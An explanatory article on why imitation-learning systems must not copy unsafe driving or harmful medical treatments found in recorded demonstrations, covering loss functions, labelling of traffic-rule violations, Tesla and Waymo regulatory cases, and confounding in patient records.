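# Unsafe driving and harmful treatment as demonstrations that learning systems must not imitate

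## Why some recorded behaviour must never be copied

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from records of someone doing it. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing it down, as in driving a car or handling objects with a robot arm. Researchers have also applied it to choosing treatments for hospital patients. But people make mistakes, and a system that faithfully copies records of what they did will copy their mistakes too. A log of ordinary driving contains lane changes that nearly ended in a crash, and a hospital database contains treatments that harmed the patient.

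### Learning from records

Each record is a demonstration, a sequence of situations and the actions that a person or an existing system took in them. A learning algorithm uses a set of demonstrations to produce a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. For a car, $s$ might include the lane markings and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and $a$ might be a steering angle and an acceleration. For a patient, $s$ might be blood pressure and laboratory values, and $a$ might be a drug and its dose.

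The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which designers specify a reward, a numerical score for doing well, and the system learns by trial and error which actions earn it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives reasons for preferring demonstrations. Rewards are hard to write, an optimiser can exploit their loopholes in ways nobody wanted, and exploratory actions can be costly or unsafe. On a public road or a hospital ward, the danger of exploration is close to decisive. A car that learned by trial and error which gaps are too short would have to drive into some of them, and a system that learned dosing the same way would have to overdose some patients. Training therefore relies on logged data, which is collected beforehand. Learning from this data alone, with no new trials, is called offline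 learning.

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats the task as prediction: given the situation, predict the action in the record. The engineer collects the data, picks a form for the policy, picks a loss (a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the recorded actions) and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ until the loss is small. For $N$ recorded pairs, a standard loss is the negative log-likelihood:

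$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The negative log-likelihood loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what the person actually did. Least squares is the other common choice, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), and it behaves differently on mixed data. Suppose that in 100 near-identical situations 80 drivers hold the wheel straight and 20 cut in with the wheel at five degrees. A policy that maximises likelihood can reproduce the mixture, while one that minimises squared error turns the wheel by one degree, which none of the drivers did. Neither loss measures whether the recorded action $a_i$ was a good idea. Imitation learning assumes that the expert provides, in the words of Gammelli and colleagues, "optimal, or at least good, behavior".

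A policy also affects which situations come up in the first place. A driver who follows too closely will meet more emergency stops. The visitation distribution captures this by measuring how often a policy meets each pair of situation and action, with later steps discounted:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Here $P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ is the probability of being in situation $s$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step has a weight of 1%, and the step a hundred later has about 0.37%. Many imitation methods try to bring the learner's whole distribution close to the expert's instead of matching one action at a time.

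Cloning recorded driving has a well-known weakness, which is that errors compound. A small prediction error takes the car slightly off the path a person would have driven. The next situation then resembles the records a little less, so the next prediction is a little worse. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run even when the physical system is stable, and gives evidence that expert data with good coverage of the possible situations avoids this.

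The textbook remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that runs the policy, has an expert supply the right action for the situations it got into, and adds those actions to the data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, likewise recommends full runs of the task, because low error on the records does not guarantee success and the records may themselves contain errors. But offline learning was meant to avoid full runs of an untested policy in real traffic.

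Some cars on public roads already use systems trained by imitation. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval of the company's driver-assistance system, describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators have driven roughly two million miles in Europe to collect this data, which Tesla calls Golden Manual data. Choosing good drivers to copy is a sensible defence against bad demonstrations, but it does not guarantee lawful driving. In 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after cars with the system engaged had entered junctions against a red light, in some cases after first coming to a complete stop. Four of the resulting crashes caused injuries. Copying may not be the cause, since a car that misread the signal could behave the same way.

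### Mediocre is one thing, undesirable another

Much of the research on learning from imperfect demonstrations assumes that their flaws are mild. A driver who brakes a little late still knows how to drive, and a system with little data can learn from the example. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out that existing methods for such data imitate both expert and weaker demonstrations, but give them different weights. They separate out undesirable demonstrations, which "should not be imitated under any circumstances", such as unsafe lane changes and traffic violations in driving, and incorrect diagnoses and harmful treatment plans in medicine. Their own algorithm, ContraDICE, trains on good and bad demonstrations together.

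Three of the four researchers had described the problem a year earlier. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) mentions unsafe driving in data collected from car users, treatments that led to bad outcomes, and inappropriate content in the conversations used to train a chatbot. But it refers to "undesirable (or suboptimal)" demonstrations as if the words were interchangeable. The later distinction is better because it changes what training should do, which is to copy mediocre demonstrations with less weight and use dangerous ones only to push the policy away from what they show.

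Hoang and colleagues distinguish harmful behaviour from mediocre behaviour more sharply in their argument than in their experiments. Lane changes and treatment plans motivate the work, but the experiments did not test them. Instead, the bad demonstrations were ten runs of a simulated robot from a standard collection, in which the controller acted at random or had reached a medium level of skill. On one task, a four-legged walker, plain cloning of the medium runs with a few expert runs mixed in scored 91.2, against 117.5 for the expert. Copying this data wholesale yielded about three quarters of expert performance, so the data was mediocre rather than harmful.

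### What a lower weight does

An invented example shows why discounting falls short. A log holds 1,000 lane changes, of which 200 are unsafe, and the safe and unsafe ones happened in situations that look alike. (Real rates depend heavily on what counts as unsafe.) If $p$ is the probability that the policy makes the unsafe change, the log-likelihood loss is proportional to

$$-\left(200\log p + 800\log(1-p)\right)$$

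and it reaches its minimum at $p = 0.2$. A perfect clone makes 20% of its lane changes unsafely, as the drivers did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) contains the general form of the point: even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly.

Now give each unsafe record a weight $w$ below 1. The minimum moves to $p = 200w/(800+200w)$.

| Weight on unsafe records | Unsafe share of lane changes | Unsafe changes per 10,000 |
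|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 1,111 |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 244 |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0 | 0%, where the remaining records apply | 0, where the remaining records apply |

Halving the weight given to unsafe examples would still leave 11% of lane changes unsafe. Cutting the weight to one hundredth would leave 0.25%, which is still a large number of manoeuvres across a fleet. Tesla counts 513 million lane changes by its system in North America, and at this hypothetical rate about 1.3 million of them would be unsafe.

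One way to avoid this is to have the policy always take its most probable action, which here would remove the unsafe lane changes. This works only when the safe action is the most common one. At a junction where most drivers roll through the stop sign, the same policy would roll through every time.

Deleting the 200 unsafe records may be good enough where the remaining data are plentiful. Probabilities sum to one, so making the safe action more likely in a recorded situation makes the unsafe one less likely. Deletion is less reliable in situations that the remaining data barely cover. Suppose instead that 150 of the 200 unsafe manoeuvres happened in dense traffic, where the log has only 10 safe ones. Deletion leaves just those 10 records, but the car will still meet dense traffic, perhaps more often than the drivers did because of covariate shift. Its behaviour there will depend on how the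 network extrapolates from emptier roads, where moving over was usually fine. The deleted records held the evidence that the gaps those drivers moved into were too small, and without them nothing in the training set distinguishes a manoeuvre that went badly 150 times from one that nobody tried.

### A prohibition is not a high price

Weights and penalties put a price on an action. If an action brings a benefit $r$ and a harm $c$, and the designer multiplies the harm by a factor $\lambda$, a policy that maximises the difference takes the action whenever $r > \lambda c$. However large $\lambda$ is, some benefit will exceed it, or some underestimate of $c$ will make it seem to. A prohibition removes the comparison. For every pair of situation and action in a forbidden set $U$, the policy should satisfy $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$, whatever the benefit. (A typical neural network never outputs exactly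 zero, so in practice designers settle for a very small bound or add a filter that blocks the action.)

Some recorded behaviour must be prohibited because it can cause irreversible harm, often to people who gain nothing from it. A better route tomorrow can make up for two minutes lost to a wrong turn, but nothing can make up for a pedestrian's death or a fatal overdose. An aggressive merge saves a passenger a few seconds, while the driver in the next lane bears much of the risk without having agreed to it. An average over all trips combines the seconds saved and the injuries into one number, so a policy can improve that number while continuing the behaviour that hurts people.

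By late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 occasions on which driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, illegally passed its school buses. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one case a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo had a strong average safety record. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its safety chief cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, but announced a software recall in the same statement, although the fault had caused no collisions. The company's safety board had reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly and still decided on the recall.

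If driverless cars injure fewer people overall, keeping them off the road because of one kind of violation would probably lead to more deaths. This is a much weaker argument against forbidding the violation itself, because passing stopped school buses isn't what keeps the crash rate low. A car can wait behind the bus and be just as careful everywhere else. The argument is stronger when obeying a prohibition would itself cause harm, and there are many such cases in traffic.

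### "Never", except when the lane is blocked

In Great Britain, drivers generally may not cross double white lines in the middle of the road when the nearer line is solid. The government's guidance, *Road markings* (2023), allows them to cross to turn into a side road or property, to pass a stationary vehicle that blocks the lane, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road-works vehicle moving at no more than 10 mph. *Lines and lane markings on the road*, which reproduces the wording of the Highway Code, the official rulebook for road users, adds that the road must be clear when passing or overtaking. The same manoeuvre is therefore lawful when overtaking a cyclist at 9 mph but unlawful when the cyclist is doing 12 mph. A policy that had learned never to cross a solid line would stay behind a broken-down van even when it could lawfully pass.

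Similarly, a dose of morphine that is routine for a patient who has taken opioids for months can stop the breathing of one who has never taken them. Because the danger depends on both the dose and the patient, a list of forbidden doses could not capture it.

A ban on copying certain behaviour can be absolute if it applies to actions in particular situations rather than to actions alone. The forbidden set $U$ therefore contains pairs $(s,a)$, where $a$ is an action and $s$ is the situation in which it is taken. For example, $U$ includes crossing the line towards an oncoming lorry but not crossing it to pass a parked van on a clear road. The system can apply the ban only as reliably as it identifies the situation.

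That dependence caused the Waymo fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains that the software had features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses, a reasonable exception to staying stopped. These features had caused no such trouble until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on past the flashing lights. The report does not attribute the fault to imitation, but it shows an exception overriding a prohibition in a situation where the exception did not apply. The fix, which Waymo installed on all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025, stopped the software from ranking "keep out of the way" above "stay stopped". It may not have been enough.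 Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete.

### What the labels have to contain

If the prohibition applies to pairs of situation and action, each pair needs its own label. A ten-minute drive recorded ten times a second yields 6,000 pairs, and a dangerous lane change lasting four seconds accounts for 40 of them. Marking the whole drive as undesirable mislabels the other 5,960, most of which are good driving. Labelling by outcome is no better, because most reckless overtaking ends without a crash and some patients die under correct treatment. Labellers therefore have to judge what the driver or doctor did given what they could know at the time.

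The record must also include the facts that determine whether an exception applies. If a log stores the car's position and the lane markings but not the parked van, a lawful crossing and a reckless one appear as the same situation and action with opposite labels, and no algorithm can learn the difference from them. The same problem arises in the morphine example if the record omits earlier prescriptions. Statisticians call such a missing influence a hidden confounder, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* devotes a chapter to imitation from demonstrations that have one.

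The recorded data may be wrong. Tesla has asked European regulators to let its system exceed the detected speed limit in some traffic, arguing in part that the detected limit can be wrong. In 668 of 680 European samples where the car exceeded that limit, it was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. An automatic labeller that marked every such case as speeding would mislabel some lawful driving. If it compared the car's speed with surrounding traffic instead, it would mark speeding as acceptable wherever everyone speeds.

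Missing an unsafe demonstration and wrongly flagging a safe one do different damage. If a reviewer of the 1,000 lane changes catches 180 of the 200 unsafe ones but also flags 40 of the 800 safe ones, cloning the rest gives 20 unsafe changes in 780, or 2.6%. That is slightly worse than labelling perfectly and giving the unsafe changes a weight of one tenth. The 40 false alarms do little harm if the engineer deletes them. They do more if training pushes the policy away from everything flagged, because a hurried reviewer is most likely to flag odd-looking but correct manoeuvres, such as crossing a solid line to get round a van. Hoang and colleagues assume well-labelled demonstrations of both kinds, and acknowledge that in practice these may not exist.

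## Unsafe driving in recorded traffic and how it is labelled

Driving logs are too large for people to judge every manoeuvre, so researchers turn traffic rules into tests that a computer can run on recorded positions and speeds. The law rarely supplies the numbers these tests need. German law, for example, requires a driver who overtakes to make sure that traffic approaching from behind "is not endangered", but does not specify a minimum distance.

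### From a law to a test

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked through the German rules for dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must then do. Exceptions go into the premise. They then replaced each phrase with a predicate, a yes-or-no statement that a computer can calculate from the data. The rule for changing lanes becomes

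$$\Box\,(\text{lane-change} \Rightarrow \text{sd-rear})$$

The box means "at every moment". The predicate "lane-change" is true when the car crosses a lane boundary, and "sd-rear" is true when the car is a safe distance from the vehicle behind it.

Other rules can only be checked across several frames of the recording. A car passes on the right, for example, if it is first behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. Software therefore converts each formula into a small state machine that steps through the recording and flags any sequence that breaks the rule. The rule against passing on the right has exceptions for dense traffic, acceleration lanes and some built-up areas, so the data must include the type of road and lane.

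Some of the predicates rely on guesswork. The law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, which Esterle and colleagues set at 10 km/h, based on a court ruling about lorries. They counted traffic as dense when eight or more vehicles were within 20 metres. They also found that two rules conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let each other in by turns. A labeller has to choose between these rules before marking either driver as in the wrong.

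### How much room a lane change needs

A distance is safe if the car behind can stop without a collision even when the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps its speed $v_r$ during the driver's reaction time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_r$. The front car, travelling at $v_f$, brakes at $b_f$. The gap must cover the reaction distance plus the rear car's braking distance, minus the front car's:

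$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_r\rho + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Suppose a car doing 27 m/s (97 km/h) moves into the path of one doing 30 m/s (108 km/h). The driver behind needs one second to react, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s². The gap must then be at least

$$30 \times 1 + \frac{30^2}{16} - \frac{27^2}{16} = 30 + 56.3 - 45.6 \approx 41 \text{ m}$$

The merging driver chooses this gap, but the driver behind has to live with it. (The formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car brakes harder than the front one, they can touch while both are still moving, so a complete checker tests for that too.)

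Most of the 41 metres comes from the reaction time, which the researcher has to assume because trajectory data don't include it. The next table applies the formula to the same lane change and to a slower one, in which the rear car travels at 10 m/s and the merging car at 9 m/s.

| Assumed reaction time | Gap needed at 30 and 27 m/s | Gap needed at 10 and 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.7 m | 1.2 m |
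| 0.5 s | 25.7 m | 6.2 m |
| 1 s | 40.7 m | 11.2 m |
| 2 s | 70.7 m | 21.2 m |

In slow traffic, a labeller that leaves out the reaction time will accept a gap of little more than a metre. Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of one second, and they say this is why they found many more unsafe following distances than an earlier study had. The safe gap also depends on the assumed braking. In the motorway example, it rises from 41 metres to 59 if the vehicle behind is a loaded van that can brake at only 6 m/s².

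### How often recorded drivers break the rules

Esterle and colleagues tested on two merging roads, one in Germany and one in China, from INTERACTION, a public collection of trajectories from dense traffic. In both countries, about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the car behind. A system that imitated these drivers perfectly would cut in too closely about as often.

That rate describes busy merging areas and probably overstates the problem elsewhere. Where a lane is ending, drivers have to merge somewhere, and the driver behind may already have decided to make room, which the test cannot detect. The rate also depends on the denominator. Crossing a lane boundary takes an instant, so unsafe lane changes make up almost none of the recorded time. Following distance, which applies continuously, was too short about 8% of the time on the German road and 4% on the Chinese one.

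Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, scored drivers on a scale instead of passing or failing them. They used the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which holds 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each from six US cities. Their distance rule is the American advice to stay three seconds behind the vehicle in front. A driver's score is the actual gap divided by the three-second gap, capped at 1. The average score was 0.867. Over half of the drivers kept the full three seconds, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75.

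The 0.867 is not the share of drivers who were safe, because a gap that satisfies the stopping formula can still score well below 1. At 30 m/s, the formula requires 41 metres, but three seconds is 90 metres, so a 41-metre gap would score only 0.45. For speed limits, the average score was 0.967, and scores below 0.75, which mean driving at least a third over the limit, were rare. The speed analysis left out vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit to exclude traffic jams.

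Near-collisions look much rarer. A common measure is time to collision, the seconds left before two road users collide if both keep their present speed and course. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi et al., 2024) applied a two-second threshold to four datasets, using a version of the measure that assumes each vehicle keeps its current acceleration. The share of road users below the threshold was 0.42% in Argoverse 2's training data, 0.05% in Lyft's, and 0.00% after rounding in nuPlan's and in the drone dataset DeepUrban. The Argoverse 2 training set contains 8.1 million road users, so 0.42% is about 34,000 of them.

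These rates are low partly because time to collision ignores sudden braking. If one car follows two metres behind another and both travel at 30 m/s, their time to collision is infinite, because they will never collide if neither changes speed. Under the stopping formula, they would need to be 30 metres apart.

Far more of the same dataset can count as dangerous under a different definition. In *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold to three seconds and added post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. They also counted pairs of interacting road users, after filtering out stationary vehicles and routine following. About 49% of the interactions in Argoverse 2 were then safety-critical, although they describe their figures for other datasets as approximate. An engineer who deleted every safety-critical example from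 Argoverse 2 could therefore lose under 1% of the road users or about half of the interactions, depending on the definition.

Some violations are common at city junctions. *SinD 2.0* is a dataset of drone recordings from six junctions with traffic lights in four Chinese cities, covering about 53,000 road users over 22.8 hours. At one junction in Chongqing, 18.06% of motor vehicles were labelled as running the red light, and at another, 52.86% were labelled as crossing a solid line before the stop line. In Tianjin the solid-line rate was 20.98%. Fixed rules generated all these labels from the trajectories, maps and signal timings, and Li and colleagues have yet to carry out a large manual check of their accuracy. The red-light rate is high enough that it would be worth ruling out a mismatch between the video and the signal data.

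Errors in recorded traffic data can look like unsafe driving. Kurenkov and colleagues counted any acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² as critical, which flagged 11.66% of road users in the Argoverse 2 training data and 9.57% in Lyft's, but only 1.32% in nuPlan's and none in DeepUrban. Drivers are unlikely to differ this much. Lyft's data contains speeds of almost 100 m/s (360 km/h), which the researchers attribute to noise, and it shows cars more than three metres over a solid line, probably because the software got their size or heading wrong. The researchers' speed test also flags anything above 14 m/s, the usual limit in towns, whatever the road's actual limit. Training a policy to avoid everything these tests flag would partly train it to avoid sensor errors and lawful driving.

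### One lane change under different tests

Some researchers base their thresholds on how drivers behave. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, translated Chinese traffic law, under which a lane change must not affect vehicles already in the target lane. To define "affect", the researchers examined lane changes in AD4CHE, a set of aerial recordings of congested Chinese highways. When the gap was between 14 and 20 metres, most of the drivers behind slowed by less than 0.35 m/s², which the researchers took to be ordinary caution. They set the minimum gap at 14 metres and the minimum time to collision at 2.3 seconds.

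Suppose that the merging driver in the motorway example leaves 20 metres. The tests described so far disagree about whether this is safe.

| Test | Gap needed at 30 and 27 m/s | Result for a 20 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping formula, 1 s reaction time | 40.7 m | Unsafe |
| Stopping formula, no reaction time | 10.7 m | Safe |
| Three-second rule of Bogdoll and colleagues | 90 m | Scores 0.22 out of 1 |
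| 14 m and 2.3 s to collision, from Yu and colleagues | 14 m | Safe |
| 2 s to collision, from Kurenkov and colleagues | 6 m | Safe |

The stopping formula with a realistic reaction time is the best of these for labelling lane changes at speed, because it is the only one that tests whether the driver behind could cope with an emergency. The 14-metre threshold comes from congested traffic and shouldn't be expected to hold at 108 km/h. Developers who use time to collision to pick out bad training examples, or who infer limits from how people drive on highways, face the same problem of choosing a threshold.

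Thresholds taken from drivers' behaviour are also circular. Yu and colleagues allowed a car at most six seconds on a lane line because 99.92% of the lane changes in their data took less time than that. The test will therefore flag 0.08% of lane changes in that data, however good or bad the drivers are. It can find unusual driving but not a dangerous habit that most drivers share.

Taking the numbers directly from the law avoids the circularity, but it groups harmless driving with dangerous driving. Chinese law requires at least 50 metres between vehicles on an expressway, even below 100 km/h. Under this rule, Yu and colleagues flagged a car travelling at 70 km/h only 8.12 metres behind the next one, a distance it would cover in 0.4 seconds. A system should learn to avoid following that closely. They also flagged a car doing 58 km/h in the innermost lane, where the minimum speed is 110 km/h.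 If the traffic ahead was also doing 58 km/h, the driver could not have obeyed the law safely, and a system that learned to avoid this behaviour would have to speed up into a queue.

### When almost everyone breaks the rule

At stop signs, the undesirable behaviour is the normal one. In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which learned from video of human driving. Musk said the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said during the drive that Tesla's data showed only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that regulators had insisted on a full stop, so Tesla had trained the system specially to make one.

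The 0.5% figure comes from a remark made during a livestream, and Kothari's report does not give the sample or the definition of a stop. A test that requires the wheels to stand still behind the line will count fewer stops than one that accepts walking pace. But even if the true figure were several times higher, full stops would still be rare in ordinary driving data.

A policy that cloned drivers who stop fully 0.5% of the time would stop fully at one sign in 200, and one that always took the most probable action would never stop fully. Discounting the rolling stops would not help much, because each would need about one twenty-thousandth the weight of a full stop for the policy to stop fully 99% of the time.

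Filtering can work, but it discards nearly everything. To collect 10,000 full stops at a rate of 0.5%, a company needs

$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.005} = 2{,}000{,}000$$

recorded approaches, of which it would throw away 1,990,000. A carmaker with millions of connected vehicles can afford that. A research group with a few hours of drone video cannot, since 1,000 recorded approaches would yield about five examples.

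The full stops left after filtering may also be mostly responses to traffic rather than to the sign, because drivers are more likely to stop completely when a pedestrian is crossing or another car is coming. If that were the reason for 90% of the full stops, only 1,000 of the 10,000 would show a driver stopping at an empty junction. A network trained on all 10,000 could learn to stop for traffic without reliably learning to stop for the sign itself. At that rate, the company would need 20 million approaches to get 10,000 stops at empty junctions.

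It is much easier to ask people to drive correctly. A hundred trained drivers could produce the 10,000 examples by making a hundred deliberate stops each, at empty junctions if necessary. Tesla's Golden Manual programme records trained operators, though Kothari does not report how the company taught its system to stop. The training had not fully worked by the time of the livestream, when the car slowed at one junction but drove over the painted stop line without halting.

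More recent results are better. In fixed-route tests Tesla ran in six European cities in 2025, the system passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%. Of the 24 kinds of road feature tested, only bus lanes, which the car had to avoid, had a lower pass rate. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or within the law, so some of the 191 failures may not have been rolling stops. Tesla classed none of them as safety-critical.

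An earlier stop-sign case had a different cause. In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could let them roll slowly through some junctions without stopping. Tesla's engineers had programmed that feature deliberately, so the company could remove it with a software update. A network that has learned to roll through stop signs from millions of drivers has no such feature to switch off, so developers have to change its training.

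### Investigations into Tesla's software

The US inquiry into red-light violations also covers other traffic offences, including driving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 for an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency began with 58 reports, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story reproduced in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The count later rose to at least 80 violations, according to a secondary source, 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*.

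NHTSA asked Tesla for data in December 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) states that the investigation will assess how well the software detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it responds to them properly. A count of violations cannot distinguish a car that fails to detect a red light, which needs better perception, from one that has learned to ignore it, which needs different training data.

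Tesla's reply shows how hard it is to find violations even in a company's own files. The company searched its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation, and most of the results were irrelevant. On 12 January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and NHTSA extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still running, alongside separate inquiries into the software's performance in poor visibility and into Tesla's crash reporting.

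Two later cases raise the same question about causes. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in which the car's driver assistance was on. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency estimates that there are 1,000 of these taxis. The evidence so far is thin, with four reported incidents, three of them from social media videos, and no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

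### The case for bending the rules

Some people doubt that a driving system should avoid every violation. Drivers expect each other to bend the rules a little, so a car that never does may surprise them. Where nearly everyone rolls through a stop sign, a driver may run into the back of a car that stops completely. If a car keeps to the speed limit in faster traffic, other drivers will brake behind it and pull out to pass. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that small deviations keep traffic flowing and are socially accepted, and that automated cars can disturb traffic if their designers ignore these deviations.

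The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Bogdoll and colleagues measured how far drivers depart from two rules, but not whether cars that obey those rules have more crashes or cause more braking behind them. Widespread tailgating shows that drivers tolerate it, but they also tolerate many things that kill people, so their tolerance is not evidence that tailgating is safe.

Tesla's European speed samples, described earlier, provide more direct data. Its cars rarely outpaced the surrounding traffic in these samples, but every sample came from a car already over the detected limit. Without a comparison group of cars that kept to the limit on the same roads, the data cannot show that matching traffic is safer.

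Tesla also reports that in North America, cars using its software had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. These figures cover the whole system, so they cannot isolate the effect of exceeding a speed limit. The company acknowledges that it could not control for weather, time of day or traffic density. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the safety statistics that Tesla uses to promote the software misleading and incomplete.

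German law already accounts for part of the argument. It forbids impeding traffic by driving slowly without good reason, and it relaxes the duty to keep right when traffic is dense. A labeller that includes these exceptions will not mark sensible adaptation as a violation. The argument does not apply to running red lights or cutting in with half the necessary gap, because these actions surprise the other driver.

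Much of the remaining concern is about predicting other drivers. A car that predicts others will roll through stop signs can wait for them without doing the same, and it can brake earlier and more gently if the driver behind seems not to expect a full stop. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the 1.99 million rolling stops in the data used to train the system to predict other drivers, even after removing them from the data used to train it to drive.

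## Harmful treatment in medical records and why it is hard to label

A researcher can check whether a lane change was unsafe from the positions and speeds of the cars involved, but no comparable calculation shows whether a treatment was wrong. Patients can die despite correct treatment or recover despite mistakes, and a drug that saves one patient can kill another. Researchers can label a recorded treatment as undesirable if the patient did badly, the treatment departed from a guideline, or experts who reviewed the case objected. All three methods depend on information that hospitals often don't record.

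### What a treatment record contains

Many researchers train treatment policies on MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019 from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It stores each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and doses, and whether the patient survived. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 6,224 patients with sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and 4,488 with dangerously low blood pressure.

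They had to simplify this data before an algorithm could learn from it. They sorted the patients' conditions into 200 groups and allowed four actions for low blood pressure: no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels), a rapid dose of epinephrine, or both drugs. Under this scheme, a correct dose of a vasopressor and a tenfold overdose are the same action, so a policy could not learn from labels to avoid the overdose.

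Bovenzi and colleagues filled in each missing measurement with the last recorded one, or with a normal value if there was no earlier measurement. This is common practice, but it can make good care look strange. If a patient's blood pressure collapses between two readings and the doctor reacts at once, the doctor appears to have given a powerful drug to a stable patient. The gaps are also not random. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025) explains that many values exist only because a clinician decided to order a test.

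The doctor's reasons are often missing too. If a patient refuses chemotherapy, the treatment data may show only that nobody gave it. *Association of geriatric assessment with multidisciplinary treatment recommendations and treatment concordance* (2026) compared the treatment that older breast cancer patients received with their medical team's recommendations. The study could count the differences but not explain them, because it had not systematically collected reasons such as side effects or the patient's wishes. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (2026), a review of the specialist meetings that plan cancer care, cites a study that linked 58.8% of departures from the meeting's recommendation to a lack of documentation.

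No record can show what would have happened under a different treatment. A patient who died after receiving a drug might have died sooner without it.

Some of the most dangerous treatments are missing from medical records because doctors never give them. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), a study of hepatitis C treatment for people who also have HIV, acknowledges that its method cannot discover a contraindication (a reason not to use a drug) that most doctors respect. Its policy might therefore recommend the drug to patients who should not take it. Any system that learns what to avoid from recorded mistakes has the same problem, because records contain the fewest violations of the rules that doctors follow most strictly.

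### Judging a treatment by its outcome

The simplest label marks a treatment as undesirable if the patient died, but this label can be badly wrong. In an invented example, 200 patients have the same infection, 100 of them severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

| Patients | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
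| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug reduces deaths among both severe and mild patients, but treated patients die almost twice as often overall as untreated ones because doctors gave the drug mostly to people who were already likely to die. This distortion is called confounding by severity. A labeller who compared only the overall death rates in the bottom row would wrongly label the drug harmful.

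If the record includes severity, a researcher can correct for it by working out the death rate for each level of severity and then averaging over all the patients:

$$P(\text{death if all receive } a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,P(\text{death} \mid a, s)$$

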